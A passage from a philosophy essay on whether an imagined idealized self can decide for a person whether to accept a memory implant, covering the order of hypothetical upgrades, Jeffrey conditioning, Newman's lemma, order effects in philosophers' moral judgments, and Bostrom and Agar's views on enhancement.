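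These dilemmas all involve harm to other people, so they can't predict Mara's answer, because the person at risk in her case is Mara herself. They do raise a doubt about the word "upgrade". *Normal Human Variation* recounts how the citalopram study became part of a dispute about whether drugs could improve people's moral decisions, with Harris on the sceptical side. Someone will think the drug made people better if they think it wrong to push the man, and worse if they think it right. A psychologist can check whether Mara's memory has improved without any opinion about the implant, but would find it much harder to judge whether her feelings have improved without an opinion about which feelings she ought to have.

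### The person Mara wishes she were

Yudkowsky's clause "more the people we wished we were" offers a way around this problem by letting the person decide which changes would be improvements. In his example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others, but would drop the plan if he hated Steve less. Fred also dreams of being a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody, and his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that such beings are a myth.

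This example depends largely on Fred's hope to stop hating. Without it, Yudkowsky would only have shown that removing a feeling can undo a decision based on it, which is as true of love as of hatred. Because Fred wants to stop hating, and would want it more as he learned more, there is a case for treating his hatred as a distortion. Yudkowsky calls this a medium-distance extrapolation. He suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, it would seem as short a step as telling Fred which box holds the diamond.

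Mara is only partly like Fred. She would gladly lose her terror of surgery, and she expects to keep wanting that. But she doesn't want to become someone who is unmoved by old quarrels, because she thinks people who feel nothing about having hurt someone are likely to do it again. The clause lets the friend imagine Mara without her terror, but not without her dread.

Yudkowsky also assumes that people wish to be better people, but many may have other priorities. Reynolds (2020), in *When deciding how to improve our personalities*, cites a study in which 78% of people wanted more of at least one of five broad personality traits, such as emotional stability or extraversion. Reynolds also reports newer research suggesting that people would rather work on traits unrelated to morality. For many people, then, the clause might produce a more relaxed and sociable self who is no kinder.

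Yudkowsky notes that the wish to be better can raise or lower spread, meaning unpredictability. Someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer, which would lower their spread. But someone who is unsure what kind of person to be may carry that uncertainty into millions of other decisions. If every self Mara might wish to be is braver about surgery, her answer becomes easier to predict. If she is torn between becoming more ambitious and becoming more content, her answer becomes harder to predict, because the ambitious Mara might take the implant and the contented one might not.

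Stuart Armstrong's essay *CEV* (coherent extrapolated volition) gives a reason to expect disagreement here. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may be equally polite to their neighbours, because ideology has little effect on how people behave from day to day and more on how they vote and which charities they support. If each could redesign the universe, their ideologies would matter most of all, and each one's paradise would probably be hell for the others. Armstrong thinks distant ideals like these will dominate the clause about the people we wished we were, so extrapolating further makes agreement harder.

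Armstrong writes about humanity as a whole, but his point also affects how the friend should question Mara. Suppose Mara and her sister both wish they had been more patient on the phone this morning. Asked to describe the finest person she could become, Mara describes someone serene who has made peace with her limits, while her sister describes someone who never stops learning. Their ideal selves could give opposite verdicts on the implant even though the sisters share the same everyday wish. A reply under Armstrong's essay suggests consulting ideals only as they apply to concrete situations people live through, which would bring the sisters' answers closer together. But the implant would be permanent, and Mara's wish about one phone call is a poor guide to what she wants from the next forty years.

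### Traits people would rather keep

People may also resist the changes that emotional control would make. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their social, emotional and cognitive traits. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate. Moral disapproval doesn't seem to explain this reluctance, because how acceptable people found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

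Douglas notes that, of nineteen traits in one survey, people were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness. Robin Hanson's *Improved Cores Unwanted* adds that few people wanted more self-confidence or self-control, while more wanted better rote memory, mathematical ability or wakefulness. Mara is therefore unusual in treating her ordinary memory as part of who she is. Many people would see her implant as a fairly superficial change and be much more protective of their temperament.

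This is awkward for an extrapolation that starts by making Mara calmer and more self-confident, and perhaps for anyone who proposes to improve character before intellect. Many people would refuse that change more firmly than the implant. The friend could reply that he is only imagining the change, which needs no permission, but he also wants to treat the imagined self's answer as Mara's own. If he told her that a bolder, sunnier Mara would have the operation, she could reasonably agree but say that this woman is someone else.

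People's resistance depends partly on the wording. When Riis and colleagues used advertising taglines that presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to enhance the less fundamental ones. This may help explain why so many people want a different personality but not a pill for it. They may be happy to become calmer if they can think of the calm as already in them. Mara might also accept the calmer self as her own if the friend described her as "you without the panic", but reject the same woman if he described her as "a calmer person than you".

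Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, found a related effect among 5,556 American adults. Each person read about one technology, and the researchers randomly varied whether it restored an ability or enhanced it, keeping the change in ability the same. About 53% said they would adopt the technology. Presenting it as an enhancement lowered that share by about five percentage points, as much as severe side effects did. Among people who read about health or productivity, about 28% said they would refuse no matter how large the benefit was. Presenting the technology as an enhancement raised the share who refused by roughly 9 points, while severe side effects raised it by only 3.5.

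Immordino and colleagues see this as a sign that many refusers were acting on principle. The refusers' explanations fit this view, since they mentioned moral boundaries, human nature and dependence far more often than would-be adopters did. For these people, the content reading looks more plausible than the distortion reading. Still, someone can feel a vague revulsion and then appeal to human nature to justify it, just as Fred appealed to the people Steve had hurt. The effect of the wording doesn't settle which reading is right, because a person can sensibly care whether a device restores something she has lost or adds something she never had.

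### Why should the cool hour count for more?

When people imagine a wiser self, they usually imagine a calm one. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith asks, "Why a cool hour, instead of a hot one?" More information can show someone that a puppy is a robot, but no fact about the world shows that dispassion is better than passion. If a thing is valuable only because the idealized self values it, there is also no separate truth about value that a strong feeling could distort. People who appeal to idealized selves don't always prefer less feeling, either. One of Carlsmith's characters, Ernesto, has to step back from his horror before he can want to cut off his hand. But another, Denny, is about to buy a grand piano with $10,000 that he knows could save several lives, and he would change his mind if he imagined those lives more vividly.

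Hume's comparison with the senses is one possible reply. But a stick that looks bent in water really is straight, and it is unclear what corresponds to the straight stick when Mara is attached to forgetting.

Another reply is that the cool hour counts for more because the person trusts it more. Carlsmith doubts that this is enough. Harriet has a sadistic desire to see her co-worker fail, and she also wishes she didn't have it. Both are desires, and it isn't obvious why the one about her own desires should win. People can also be torn about which of their moods to trust, and then their preferences don't settle which hour counts for more.

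A better reply is that strong feeling tends to crowd out everything it isn't about. When Mara is terrified, she thinks about the knife and not about her grandmother, her work or even her wish to stay herself. An hour later all of these matter to her again, and she still doesn't want a brain injury. Her calmer answer deserves more weight because more of what she cares about had a chance to affect it, including the things she feels strongly about. This reply doesn't assume that calm is good in itself, so it also explains why Denny needs more feeling. He is calm, but the lives he could save have hardly affected his decision.

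Carlsmith could still ask why many concerns should outweigh a single intense one. Some people would rather live by their most passionate moments, and this reply gives them no reason to stop. It can persuade only someone who, like Mara, wants her other concerns to count. Even for her, it justifies little more than waiting for a panic to pass. If she is calm, has the right figures, and still doesn't want to be a person who forgets nothing, making her even calmer would not correct a mistake.

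## When the order of upgrades matters

After the friend decides which upgrades to imagine for Mara, he still has to choose their order. The order matters because each upgrade changes the person who receives the next one. For example, a calm Mara might use a better memory differently from an anxious Mara.

We can treat each upgrade as a function, a rule that takes Mara in one state and returns her in another. Her state includes everything about her that could affect the verdict, such as her beliefs, memories, feelings and habits of thought. Let *s* be her present state, *M* better recall and *E* emotional regulation. Then *E*(*M*(*s*)) is Mara after recall followed by regulation, and *M*(*E*(*s*)) is Mara after regulation followed by recall. The upgrades *commute* if both orders lead to the same extrapolated self, whatever state she starts in. Washing and drying a shirt, for example, don't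 commute, because a shirt that is dried and then washed ends up wet.

The friend's four upgrades (knowledge, quicker thought, memory and emotional control) form 16 different sets, including the empty one, and he can put all four in 24 different orders. The number of sequences without repetition, from no upgrades to all four, is 1 + 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 65, which counts his 64 routes and the one where nothing changes. If all the upgrades commute, only the set matters, so the 65 sequences lead to at most 16 different Maras. He can check this by testing whether each of the six pairs of upgrades commutes in every state, without comparing all 24 orders, because repeatedly swapping neighbours turns any order into any other.

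### A worked example

Suppose Mara accepts the implant if its benefit to her exceeds her worry about it. The benefit is 7 and the worry is 8, so she now refuses. Emotional regulation halves whatever worry she has at the time. Better recall adds 4 to her worry by bringing back losses she had forgotten, such as a friendship that ended over an old grievance.

| Route | Worry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
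| No upgrade | 8 | Refuse |
| Recall alone | 8 + 4 = 12 | Refuse |
| Regulation alone | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 | Accept |
| Regulation, then recall | 8 ÷ 2 + 4 = 8 | Refuse |
| Recall, then regulation | (8 + 4) ÷ 2 = 6 | Accept |

The same two upgrades, at the same sizes, lead to opposite verdicts depending on their order. If regulation comes first, it halves only the old worry, and the losses remembered afterward are felt at full strength. If it comes second, it halves both the old worry and the force of the remembered losses.

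Even when the order of upgrades affects how worried Mara ends up, it won't always change her decision. If her worry starts at *w*, it ends at *w*/2 + 4 in one order and *w*/2 + 2 in the other. The gap is always 2, which matters only when the decision is close. In either order, she would accept enhancement with a benefit of 9 and refuse it with a benefit of 5.

The result also depends on what "regulation" means. The table treats it as a one-time change, such as a therapist helping Mara work through the memories she has now. If regulation is instead a lasting capacity that also halves any later worry, regulation followed by recall gives 4 + 2 = 6. Recall followed by regulation still gives 6, so she accepts in either order. Describing the imagined Mara only as having "better emotional control" therefore doesn't determine whether she accepts.

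Some pairs of upgrades need no such care because their order doesn't matter. If accurate surgical figures take 3 off Mara's worry and recall adds 4, the total is 9 in either order, because each upgrade adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Order can matter when one upgrade changes how much another contributes. The example is far simpler than a mind, so it can't show how common this is in real people, but it does show that opposite verdicts don't require strange psychology.

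### When new evidence commutes

Probability theory has a well-developed answer to whether order matters when someone updates her beliefs. If she follows Bayes' rule, she responds to a new fact by ruling out the possibilities it excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. When she learns two facts, she rules out the same possibilities whichever she learns first, so ordinary Bayesian updating commutes, meaning that the order doesn't affect her final beliefs.

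Often, though, evidence makes something more or less likely without settling it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases:

*q*(*A*) = *e*₁*p*(*A* | *E*₁) + … + *e*ₙ*p*(*A* | *E*ₙ)

*E*₁ to *E*ₙ are the possibilities that the evidence bears on, and *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are their new probabilities. *p*(*A* | *E*₁) is the old probability of *A* if *E*₁ is true, and *q*(*A*) is the new probability of *A*. The person decides how likely each possibility now is, and the rule adjusts her other beliefs to match.

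Suppose Mara is 50% sure that the implant is safe. She glimpses an encouraging headline, and the rule's first input is "80% sure". She then notices a nurse's worried look, and the second input is "40% sure". She ends at 40%. If the same inputs come in the opposite order, she ends at 80%, because the later figure replaces the earlier one.

This apparent defect in the rule comes from the inputs, which don't describe the evidence properly. "40% sure" reflects both the nurse's look and everything Mara already believed, including what she took from the headline. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made this point to Jeffrey in letters in the late 1950s, and Hartry Field (1978) worked out how to describe the contribution of the new evidence alone. Wagner's *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002) states the solution in terms of Bayes factors, which are ratios of new odds to old odds. Identical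 learning means identical Bayes factors, and when these are the inputs, the order of the revisions doesn't change the result.

In Mara's case, the headline moves her odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a factor of 4. The nurse's look then moves them from 4:1 to 2:3, a factor of one sixth. If she sees the nurse first, her odds fall to 1:6, about 14%, and the headline then raises them to 4:6, or 40%, the same as in the original order. Marc Lange (2000) defended Jeffrey's rule on similar grounds, arguing that if the same percentages appear in reverse order, the experiences behind them can't have been the same.

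Evidence about one question can also change the answer to another. Jeffrey's figures, reworked in Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, fit two of Mara's questions. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that the operation is safe and a 50% chance that old quarrels would still fade, and thinks they are less likely to fade if the operation is safe. Evidence that raises the chance of safety to 50% lowers the chance of fading to about 45%. If further evidence then returns the chance of fading to 50%, the chance of safety falls to about 49%. In the opposite order, setting fading to 50% changes nothing because it is already there, and she finishes with safety at 50% and fading at about 45%. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that two revisions with fixed percentages give the same result in either order only when neither changes the probabilities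 that the other sets.

Mara's friend can make the same mistake with an upgrade by describing it as a target. If regulation means "set her worry to 4", she ends at 4 when it comes after recall and at 8 when it comes before. He should describe the change rather than the level she ends at. Even that may not be enough, because "halve the worry" and "add 4" both describe changes, yet their order still affects the result. Evidence can be taken in any order because every piece multiplies the odds, but Mara's upgrades may not all combine this way.

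### Does refining one's values commute?

Mara's upgrades may change what she values as well as what she believes. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) presents a theorem about someone who is unsure about her own values and can divide an option into more specific versions before she chooses. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. Dividing it looks like a loss to each until they distinguish several ways to divide it. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so one of those ways gives both what they want.

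Mara could divide her refusal in the same way, into refusing but keeping a searchable diary, and refusing and carrying on as before. Suppose she values refusing at 0. She thinks one version is worth 2 and the other −2, but she doesn't yet know which is which, and without further thought she is equally likely to end up with either. If she works out which is better before she acts, she can choose that version, so she expects to gain 2.

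In general, let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the values she will give the two versions, and let *q* be the chance that she would end up with the first if she didn't distinguish them. *U*₀ is the value she gives the undivided option now, and E stands for an average over what she might discover. Then:

E[max(*u*₁, *u*₂)] > E[*qu*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂] = *U*₀

The better of two versions is never worth less than a weighted average of them, and it is worth more whenever they differ. The proof assumes that she thinks they might differ, and that her present value for the option equals the average value she expects to give it after refining. Under these conditions, refining the option she currently likes best has a strictly positive expected value, as long as she gives up nothing to do it. London and Mohseni also show that each further refinement in a chain raises the expected value again.

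This is a good reason for Mara to think before choosing, but none of the theorems compares one order of refinement with another. Two sequences of refinements could each be worth following at every step and still lead her to different choices. When refining also involves some loss, London and Mohseni's rule is to continue until the expected gain from the next step is smaller than that loss. The rule assumes that each step is worth less than the one before, so it assumes the steps already come in a favourable order. If Mara began with trivial distinctions, she might stop before she thought of the diary.

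The theorem also doesn't cover the upgrades in the worked example. Halving Mara's worry raises the net value of the implant from −1 to 3, and she can foresee this, so the value she assigns it now differs from the value she expects to assign it later. London and Mohseni deliberately exclude such cases because they are modelling people who spell out commitments they already have, not people whose preferences change. Their result therefore supports imagining that Mara has thought harder about her options, but not that she has become calmer.

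### Why a person's upgrades might not commute

In the worked example, order matters because regulation revises Mara's worry only once. Many real attitudes seem to work like this. People judge someone, forget most of the evidence and keep the judgment. Suppose a calmer Mara forgives her sister for a quarrel she only half remembers. Her recall then improves and she remembers her sister's exact words, but she regards the matter as closed. If she had recalled the words first, she would have had to decide whether she could forgive them.

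The friend could deal with this by having Mara review all her old judgments after every upgrade. That would help if she reviewed them impartially, but she would review them with whatever outlook the earlier upgrades had given her.

Early conclusions can also steer what Mara looks into next. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith describes someone who happens to meet Suzy, a fan of the Stoics and of cryptocurrency, and follows her to Delaware. He is soon reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians. Mara might start with an article about patients who regret their implants, join a group for such patients, and hear a hundred more stories like it. If she had started with an article about grateful patients, she might have joined a different group.

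Carlsmith thinks the order might matter even if Mara gets all the information in the end, so that both Maras hear from both groups. He imagines two versions of a person who learn the same facts, read the same novels and have the same experiences, but in a different order, and end up with very different values as a result. A perfect Bayesian's beliefs couldn't diverge like this, but Mara might discount the grateful patients because she has already decided that they are deceiving themselves. Her values might also change as she reads, and Bayes' rule doesn't cover changes in values.

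After one upgrade, Mara may also decline the other. With regulation alone, her worry is 4. She feels fine and sees no point in revisiting old losses, so she declines better recall. She accepts the implant. With recall alone, her worry is 12, which she thinks is right for someone with her memories, so she declines regulation. She refuses the implant. The friend offered both Maras the same two upgrades, but they end with worries of 4 and 12, much further apart than the 8 and 6 they would have reached by taking both.

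He could overrule them, since he is only imagining the upgrades. Carlsmith raises a harder version of this problem, in which someone with little interest in the truth might use an early upgrade to shut down inquiry and make a comfortable self-deception permanent. If the idealized version of this person has to face the facts anyway, the final self has gone through changes that an earlier self rejected. If not, whichever upgrade comes first may determine whether the others happen.

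Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, adds in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that early steps can shift the balance of power. This is obvious in a group, where the people who gain influence first can shape everything that follows, but he thinks it also matters for an individual with conflicting desires. Part of Mara wants peace and part of her wants to remember her grandmother properly. Regulation might strengthen the wish for peace, which would then have more influence over every later choice.

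### Philosophers who judged the same cases in a different order

Some experiments test whether an early judgment affects a later one even among professional philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in varying order. One pair contained two runaway-train dilemmas, Switch (pulling the lever) and Push (pushing someone into the train's path).

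Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the experiment in 2015 with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics, all with graduate degrees (*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*). Some participants saw Drop in place of Push. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim, so nobody has to touch him. The table gives the percentage who rated the two dilemmas in a pair as morally equivalent.

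| Participants and dilemmas | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| 2012: philosophers, Switch and Push | 54% | 73% |
| 2012: other academics, Switch and Push | 55% | 71% |
| 2012: non-academics, Switch and Push | 53% | 68% |
| 2015: all participants, Switch and Push | 24% | 45% |
| 2015: all participants, Switch and Drop | 46% | 70% |
| 2015: ethics specialists, Switch with Push or Drop | 26% | 56% |

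Order mostly affects judgments of Switch. People who have just condemned pushing someone tend to condemn pulling the lever as well, but approving of the lever first doesn't lead people to approve of pushing. In 2015, the average rating of Switch on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad) was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, while Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. If Mara's feelings work similarly, judging her worst quarrel first could make her harsher about the mild ones, but starting with the mild ones might not soften her view of the worst.

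Neither expertise nor reflection stopped the order of the cases from influencing people's judgments. In a 2015 study, half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who said they already knew the dilemmas, had expertise on them or had a stable opinion about them. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later research has confirmed that order influences moral philosophers.

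These ratings still don't quite test what Mara's friend needs to know. Someone who sees Switch first rates it before seeing Push, so she may judge it differently because she has less to compare it with. A test of whether order matters would have to compare people who have had all the same experiences in different orders. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on these famous cases are unlikely to learn anything new from rereading them. That is plausible, but asking a question after both dilemmas would be a cleaner test.

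At the end of the 2012 study, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. It is a traditional justification for treating Push as worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had seen Switch first, and 46% if they had seen Push first. When the order of a second pair of dilemmas, about moral luck, encouraged the same answer, the figures were 70% and 28%. For people with a doctorate in philosophy and a background in ethics, they were 62% and 29%. All participants had read the same dilemmas by then, so the gap can't be explained by differences in which ones they had read.

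That result did not recur in 2015, when 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first. The later study had no moral luck cases and put other dilemmas between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine. Only 66 philosophers were both unfamiliar with the earlier research and in conditions close to the original ones, too few for a fair comparison. So there is strong evidence that order affects judgments about individual cases, but only mixed evidence that it affects the general principles people hold after seeing all the cases.

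The influence of a questionnaire probably also fades. Schwitzgebel thinks opinions are unstable from one occasion to the next, not that the order of two dilemmas permanently changes anyone's philosophy. If Mara's early impressions fade in the same way, they could disappear over fifty years of imagined growth. But if she chooses books, friends or further upgrades because of them, they could have effects long after she has forgotten them. The experiments stop after a few minutes, so they can't show which is more likely.

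### Can the friend check one step at a time?

The friend can't follow every possible Mara to the end of every route. Computer scientists have a similar problem with programs that simplify expressions. A program can work out (3 + 5) × (10 − 4) by doing the addition first or the subtraction first, and both routes give 48. With a long expression there may be too many routes to try, so computer scientists look for a guarantee that all of them give the same result.

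Max Newman proved in 1942 that a process has exactly one endpoint from each starting point if it meets two conditions. The process must always stop, and every one-step fork must be able to rejoin. A fork is a point where two different next steps are possible, and it rejoins if both sides can reach the same state, however many further steps that takes. This result is called *Newman's lemma* and appears in many places, including *Undecidability of Confluence for Binary Length-Reducing Cycle Rewriting* (2026).

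The proof is short. Suppose some state could lead to two different endpoints, *a* and *b*, through two different first steps. Those first steps form a fork, so their results can rejoin at some later state, which itself leads to an endpoint *c*. Since *a* and *b* differ, *c* must differ from at least one of them. So one of the two first steps leads to a state that also has two possible endpoints. The same argument then applies to that state, and to the next one, without end. But the process always stops, so no state can have two endpoints after all. (If both endpoints lie beyond the same first step, the argument simply starts from the state after it.)

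If the friend uses each of his four upgrades at most once, the process stops after at most four steps, and whether order matters depends on whether the forks rejoin. In the worked example, Mara's first fork leads to a worry of 12 after recall or 4 after regulation. With one-time regulation, the remaining upgrade takes her to 6 if recall came first and 8 if regulation did, and she has no steps left to close the gap. With lasting regulation, she reaches 6 in either order, so the fork rejoins.

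A longer extrapolation may never end. Mara could always read another book or think for another year. Carlsmith describes wanting ten copies of himself to spend a thousand years checking each step of his idealization. He then wonders why not a hundred copies or a billion years, and who would check the copies. The friend can impose a deadline, but that brings back the problem of when to ask for the verdict.

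If the process isn't guaranteed to stop, it may have more than one endpoint even if every fork rejoins. Suppose Mara leans towards the implant, and can either accept it for good or start leaning against it. Once she leans against it, she can either refuse it for good or go back to leaning towards it. Every fork rejoins, because if Mara changes her mind instead of deciding for good, she can change it back and then make the decision she passed up. Yet she can still end up either accepting for good or refusing for good.

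Endless wavering is sometimes harmless. *A Formalization of Abstract Rewriting in Agda* (2026) proves a version of the lemma that replaces the requirement that rewriting always stops with a weaker condition. In its example, two expressions can turn into each other forever, but the rules that lead out of the loop produce the same result. Similarly, Mara could switch between two moods for years without affecting the verdict if she would reach the same decision from either.

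Mara's route may also depend on chance, such as whom she happens to meet, and then perhaps we can say only that she will settle on an answer with probability 1. *Probabilistic Rewriting and Asymptotic Behaviour* (2018) gives a counterexample to the natural analogue of Newman's lemma for such processes. A process that stops with probability 1 can still have infinitely long routes, so the lemma's proof, which assumes that every route ends, no longer works.

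The condition about forks may fail for people too. A Mara who has turned down better recall may never want it again, and one who has read a persuasive book can't go back to not having read it. The Mara who has read it and the Mara who hasn't could still converge if the second reads it later and reacts in the same way, but Carlsmith doubts this would happen. No experiment on Mara can settle the matter, because she can take only one side of each fork. Researchers could send different people down each side, but they would learn about the average person and not about her.

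The friend needs only the same verdict at the end of each route, not the same Mara. Matching verdicts in the middle of a route are not enough, because a later upgrade can make them differ. Suppose one imagined Mara has a worry of 12 and another has a worry of 16. With a benefit of 7, both refuse. If the friend then halves their worry, the first drops to 6 and accepts, while the second drops to 8 and still refuses.

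## Can an enhanced self judge enhancement fairly?

When Mara's friend imagines her with a far better memory, he imagines her with roughly what the clinic offered her. Asking this imagined Mara about the implant is like asking a recent convert whether to convert. The convert knows the life from the inside, but nobody expects her to call it a mistake. The Mara who refused isn't an ideal judge either, since she has never had the kind of memory the implant would give her.

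The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Nicholas Agar both appeal to a fuller understanding of enhancement but reach opposite verdicts on it, mainly because they consult different judges.

### Two appeals to fuller understanding

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) argues that people should explore "posthuman" lives, meaning lives with capacities far beyond those of present humans. One objection is that most people don't want what such lives would contain. Bostrom answers with Lewis's theory of value. On his reading, your values are exactly the things you would want to want, given perfect acquaintance with them and the clearest thinking you could manage.

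Nobody is perfectly acquainted with a posthuman life. Bostrom compares us with chimpanzees, who lack the mental equipment to grasp human ambitions, philosophy or the subtleties of friendship. We too may lack the faculties to understand what posthumans would care about. If we had those faculties, we might want to want some of it. So some posthuman goods may already be values for us, because of our current dispositions, even though we don't want them and don't yet wish we did.

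On this theory, Mara's present lack of interest doesn't settle whether perfect recall is a value for her. Acquaintance with it might win her over, or it might put her off for good.

Agar thinks that if we fully understood radical enhancement, we would prefer to stay much as we are. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) reports that Agar accepts *moderate* enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans, but rejects *radical* enhancement, which greatly exceeds those levels. His benchmarks include Albert Einstein's intellect and Usain Bolt's speed. An implant that gave Mara the memory of an unusually retentive person would be moderate, while one that let her recall nearly everything she reads or lives through would probably be radical.

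Agar's argument in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* starts from the claim that much of what we value most depends on our having roughly human abilities. Jane Austen's novels matter to us because they teach us about human beings, and we value the distinctively human ways we relate to the people closest to us. Some of this value lies in the activity itself. A chess player could earn prize money in other ways, but can get the pleasure of working out an endgame only by playing, and only if the player's mind has to work it out.

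Radical enhancement would also bring what Agar calls *transformative change*, an alteration that warrants a significant change in how a person values her experiences, beliefs or achievements. Afterwards, Austen and the endgame might mean little to her. That is a loss by her current standards, and she might not feel it later only because her standards would have changed. Agar concludes that a person who foresaw all this would decline.

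Bostrom and Agar could agree about almost every fact, including that an enhanced person would care about different things, but they disagree about what it takes to understand the change. Bostrom's judge understands posthuman life by having the faculties to live it, whereas Agar's judge understands it the way someone who still loves Austen's novels might understand that she will lose interest in them.

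Bostrom needs his judge's reaction to show something about the person as she is now. A glass is fragile now if it would break when struck. But if someone tempers it first, striking it tests the tempered glass. If Mara can become acquainted with perfect recall only by having it, her reaction might similarly show what the implant has made of her rather than what she was already disposed to want.

Bostrom points out that education can transform someone's intellectual life without ending the original person, and he thinks that adding capacities threatens identity less than removing them. Few people would say that a student's new love of Proust isn't really hers. But he also accepts that some posthuman lives may be so different from ours that no human could live one and still be the same person. The more the judge differs from Mara, the less reason we have to think her judgment reveals Mara's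 values, and the faculties that let the judge understand the implanted life are part of that difference.

### Who has seen both sides?

The friend could put his question to the Mara who lacks the implant, to an imagined Mara who has it, or to an imagined Mara who had it for some years before a surgeon removed it.

Without the implant, Mara knows exactly what she would be giving up, including how a quarrel with her sister fades over a month and how it feels to reread a novel after forgetting the ending. But she can only guess at what perfect recall is like. With the implant, she knows perfect recall directly and can still remember her earlier life. However, she remembers only the parts that her old memory kept, and she recalls them with a mind that no longer forgets.

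Former users seem better placed, since they have lived both ways. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) opens with a remark by the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, who thought that anyone who had been an angel for an hour would return even to the brightest throne on earth with more disgust than we would now feel on entering a dungeon. He may be right, but the disgust could arise because angelic life really is that much better or because any life looks poor to someone who has just lost a better one.

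Removing a memory implant would bring a further difficulty, because Mara would need perfect recall to remember accurately what perfect recall was like. A year after the implant is removed, her memories of it would be as blurred and selective as her memories of everything else.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, gives an extreme version of the worry about loss. A fully informed self might find its ordinary counterpart so limited that it thought the counterpart better off dead, much as someone might think they would be better off dead than severely brain damaged. The judgment could come from the contrast between the two lives, even if the ordinary life was a good one.

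Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) think this objection also threatens Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolating one person's volition, which they discuss in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. A reader of their essay replied that such a judge wouldn't recommend death, because it could recommend raising the person to its own level. That verdict is kinder, but it makes the friend's question pointless, because a judge who finds every unenhanced life inadequate will recommend the implant to anyone who asks.

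### Testing the charge of bias

Yudkowsky, commenting on the same essay, suggests that Sobel's problem comes from a known quirk of human judgment. People evaluate changes relative to their current situation, and they typically give a loss 2 to 2.5 times the weight of an equal gain.

Suppose that Mara values perfect recall at 10 and the ability to let memories fade at 8, and that each judge counts losses double.

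| Judge | Gain | Loss | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the implant, offered it | Recall: +10 | Fading: −16 | −6 | Stay without it |
| With the implant, offered its removal | Fading: +8 | Recall: −20 | −12 | Keep it |

Both judges prefer the condition they are in. Swapping the values, so that fading is worth 10 and recall 8, makes the totals −12 and −6, and again neither judge wants to change. The enhanced and unenhanced judges are equally biased towards their own conditions.

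Yudkowsky's remedy is to have the extrapolated self evaluate outcomes directly, without treating either condition as the starting point. Recall then scores higher, 10 to 8. This would remove the doubling, but someone still has to assign the 10 and the 8, and Agar argues that the implant would change those figures too. If Mara came to value fading at 2 after living with perfect recall, correcting for loss aversion wouldn't restore the 8.

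Approval after the fact can therefore be worth very little. In the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens take over the minds and bodies of sleeping humans (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Truly Human Enhancement*). A pod alien would be glad of the change, but Agar (2018), in *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, argues that we shouldn't welcome it even if we were convinced that we would have very positive experiences as pod aliens.

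An enhanced self's approval is weak evidence that a change was good if that self would probably have approved of a bad change too. Suppose 95% of users approve of good implants, and 90% approve of bad ones because bad implants also change their users' tastes. A friend who starts out 50% sure that an implant is good should be only 51% sure after hearing a user praise it. If only 30% of users approve of bad implants, the same praise should make him 76% sure.

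An alien takeover leaves nobody who could complain. Mara's implant might be different, because it acts on her recall without changing her temper or affections, at least at first. If old quarrels tormented her, she could say so. The charge of bias is more serious when the target enhancement changes what a person feels, such as a device that makes her content with everything. It also becomes more serious over time, as perfect recall gradually changes what Mara reads, whom she sees and what she cares about.

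The friend can reduce the problem by having the present Mara write her questions down first. Does she still ring her sister? How often does she remember an old argument without meaning to? Has she forgiven anyone since the operation? An implanted Mara can answer these without saying whether she is glad she got the implant. Her answers would tell the present Mara much of what she wanted to know, in terms of things she already cares about.

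This helps less with changes that the two Maras would describe differently. In a 2008 essay, Bostrom imagines the early stages of becoming posthuman. You concentrate better, your conversation is wittier, and you notice structure in music that you had never noticed before. You stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends, and find new ones to talk to about things that now seem more important. He writes that your life improves by any reasonable criteria as you take these steps.

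But the old friends are gone, and the person who decided they mattered less was already enhanced. Someone who loved those weekends might see the same story as a warning. Bostrom could reply that people outgrow friends without any technology and usually don't regret it. That is true, but they too are judging the change after it has changed them.

### Becoming a vampire

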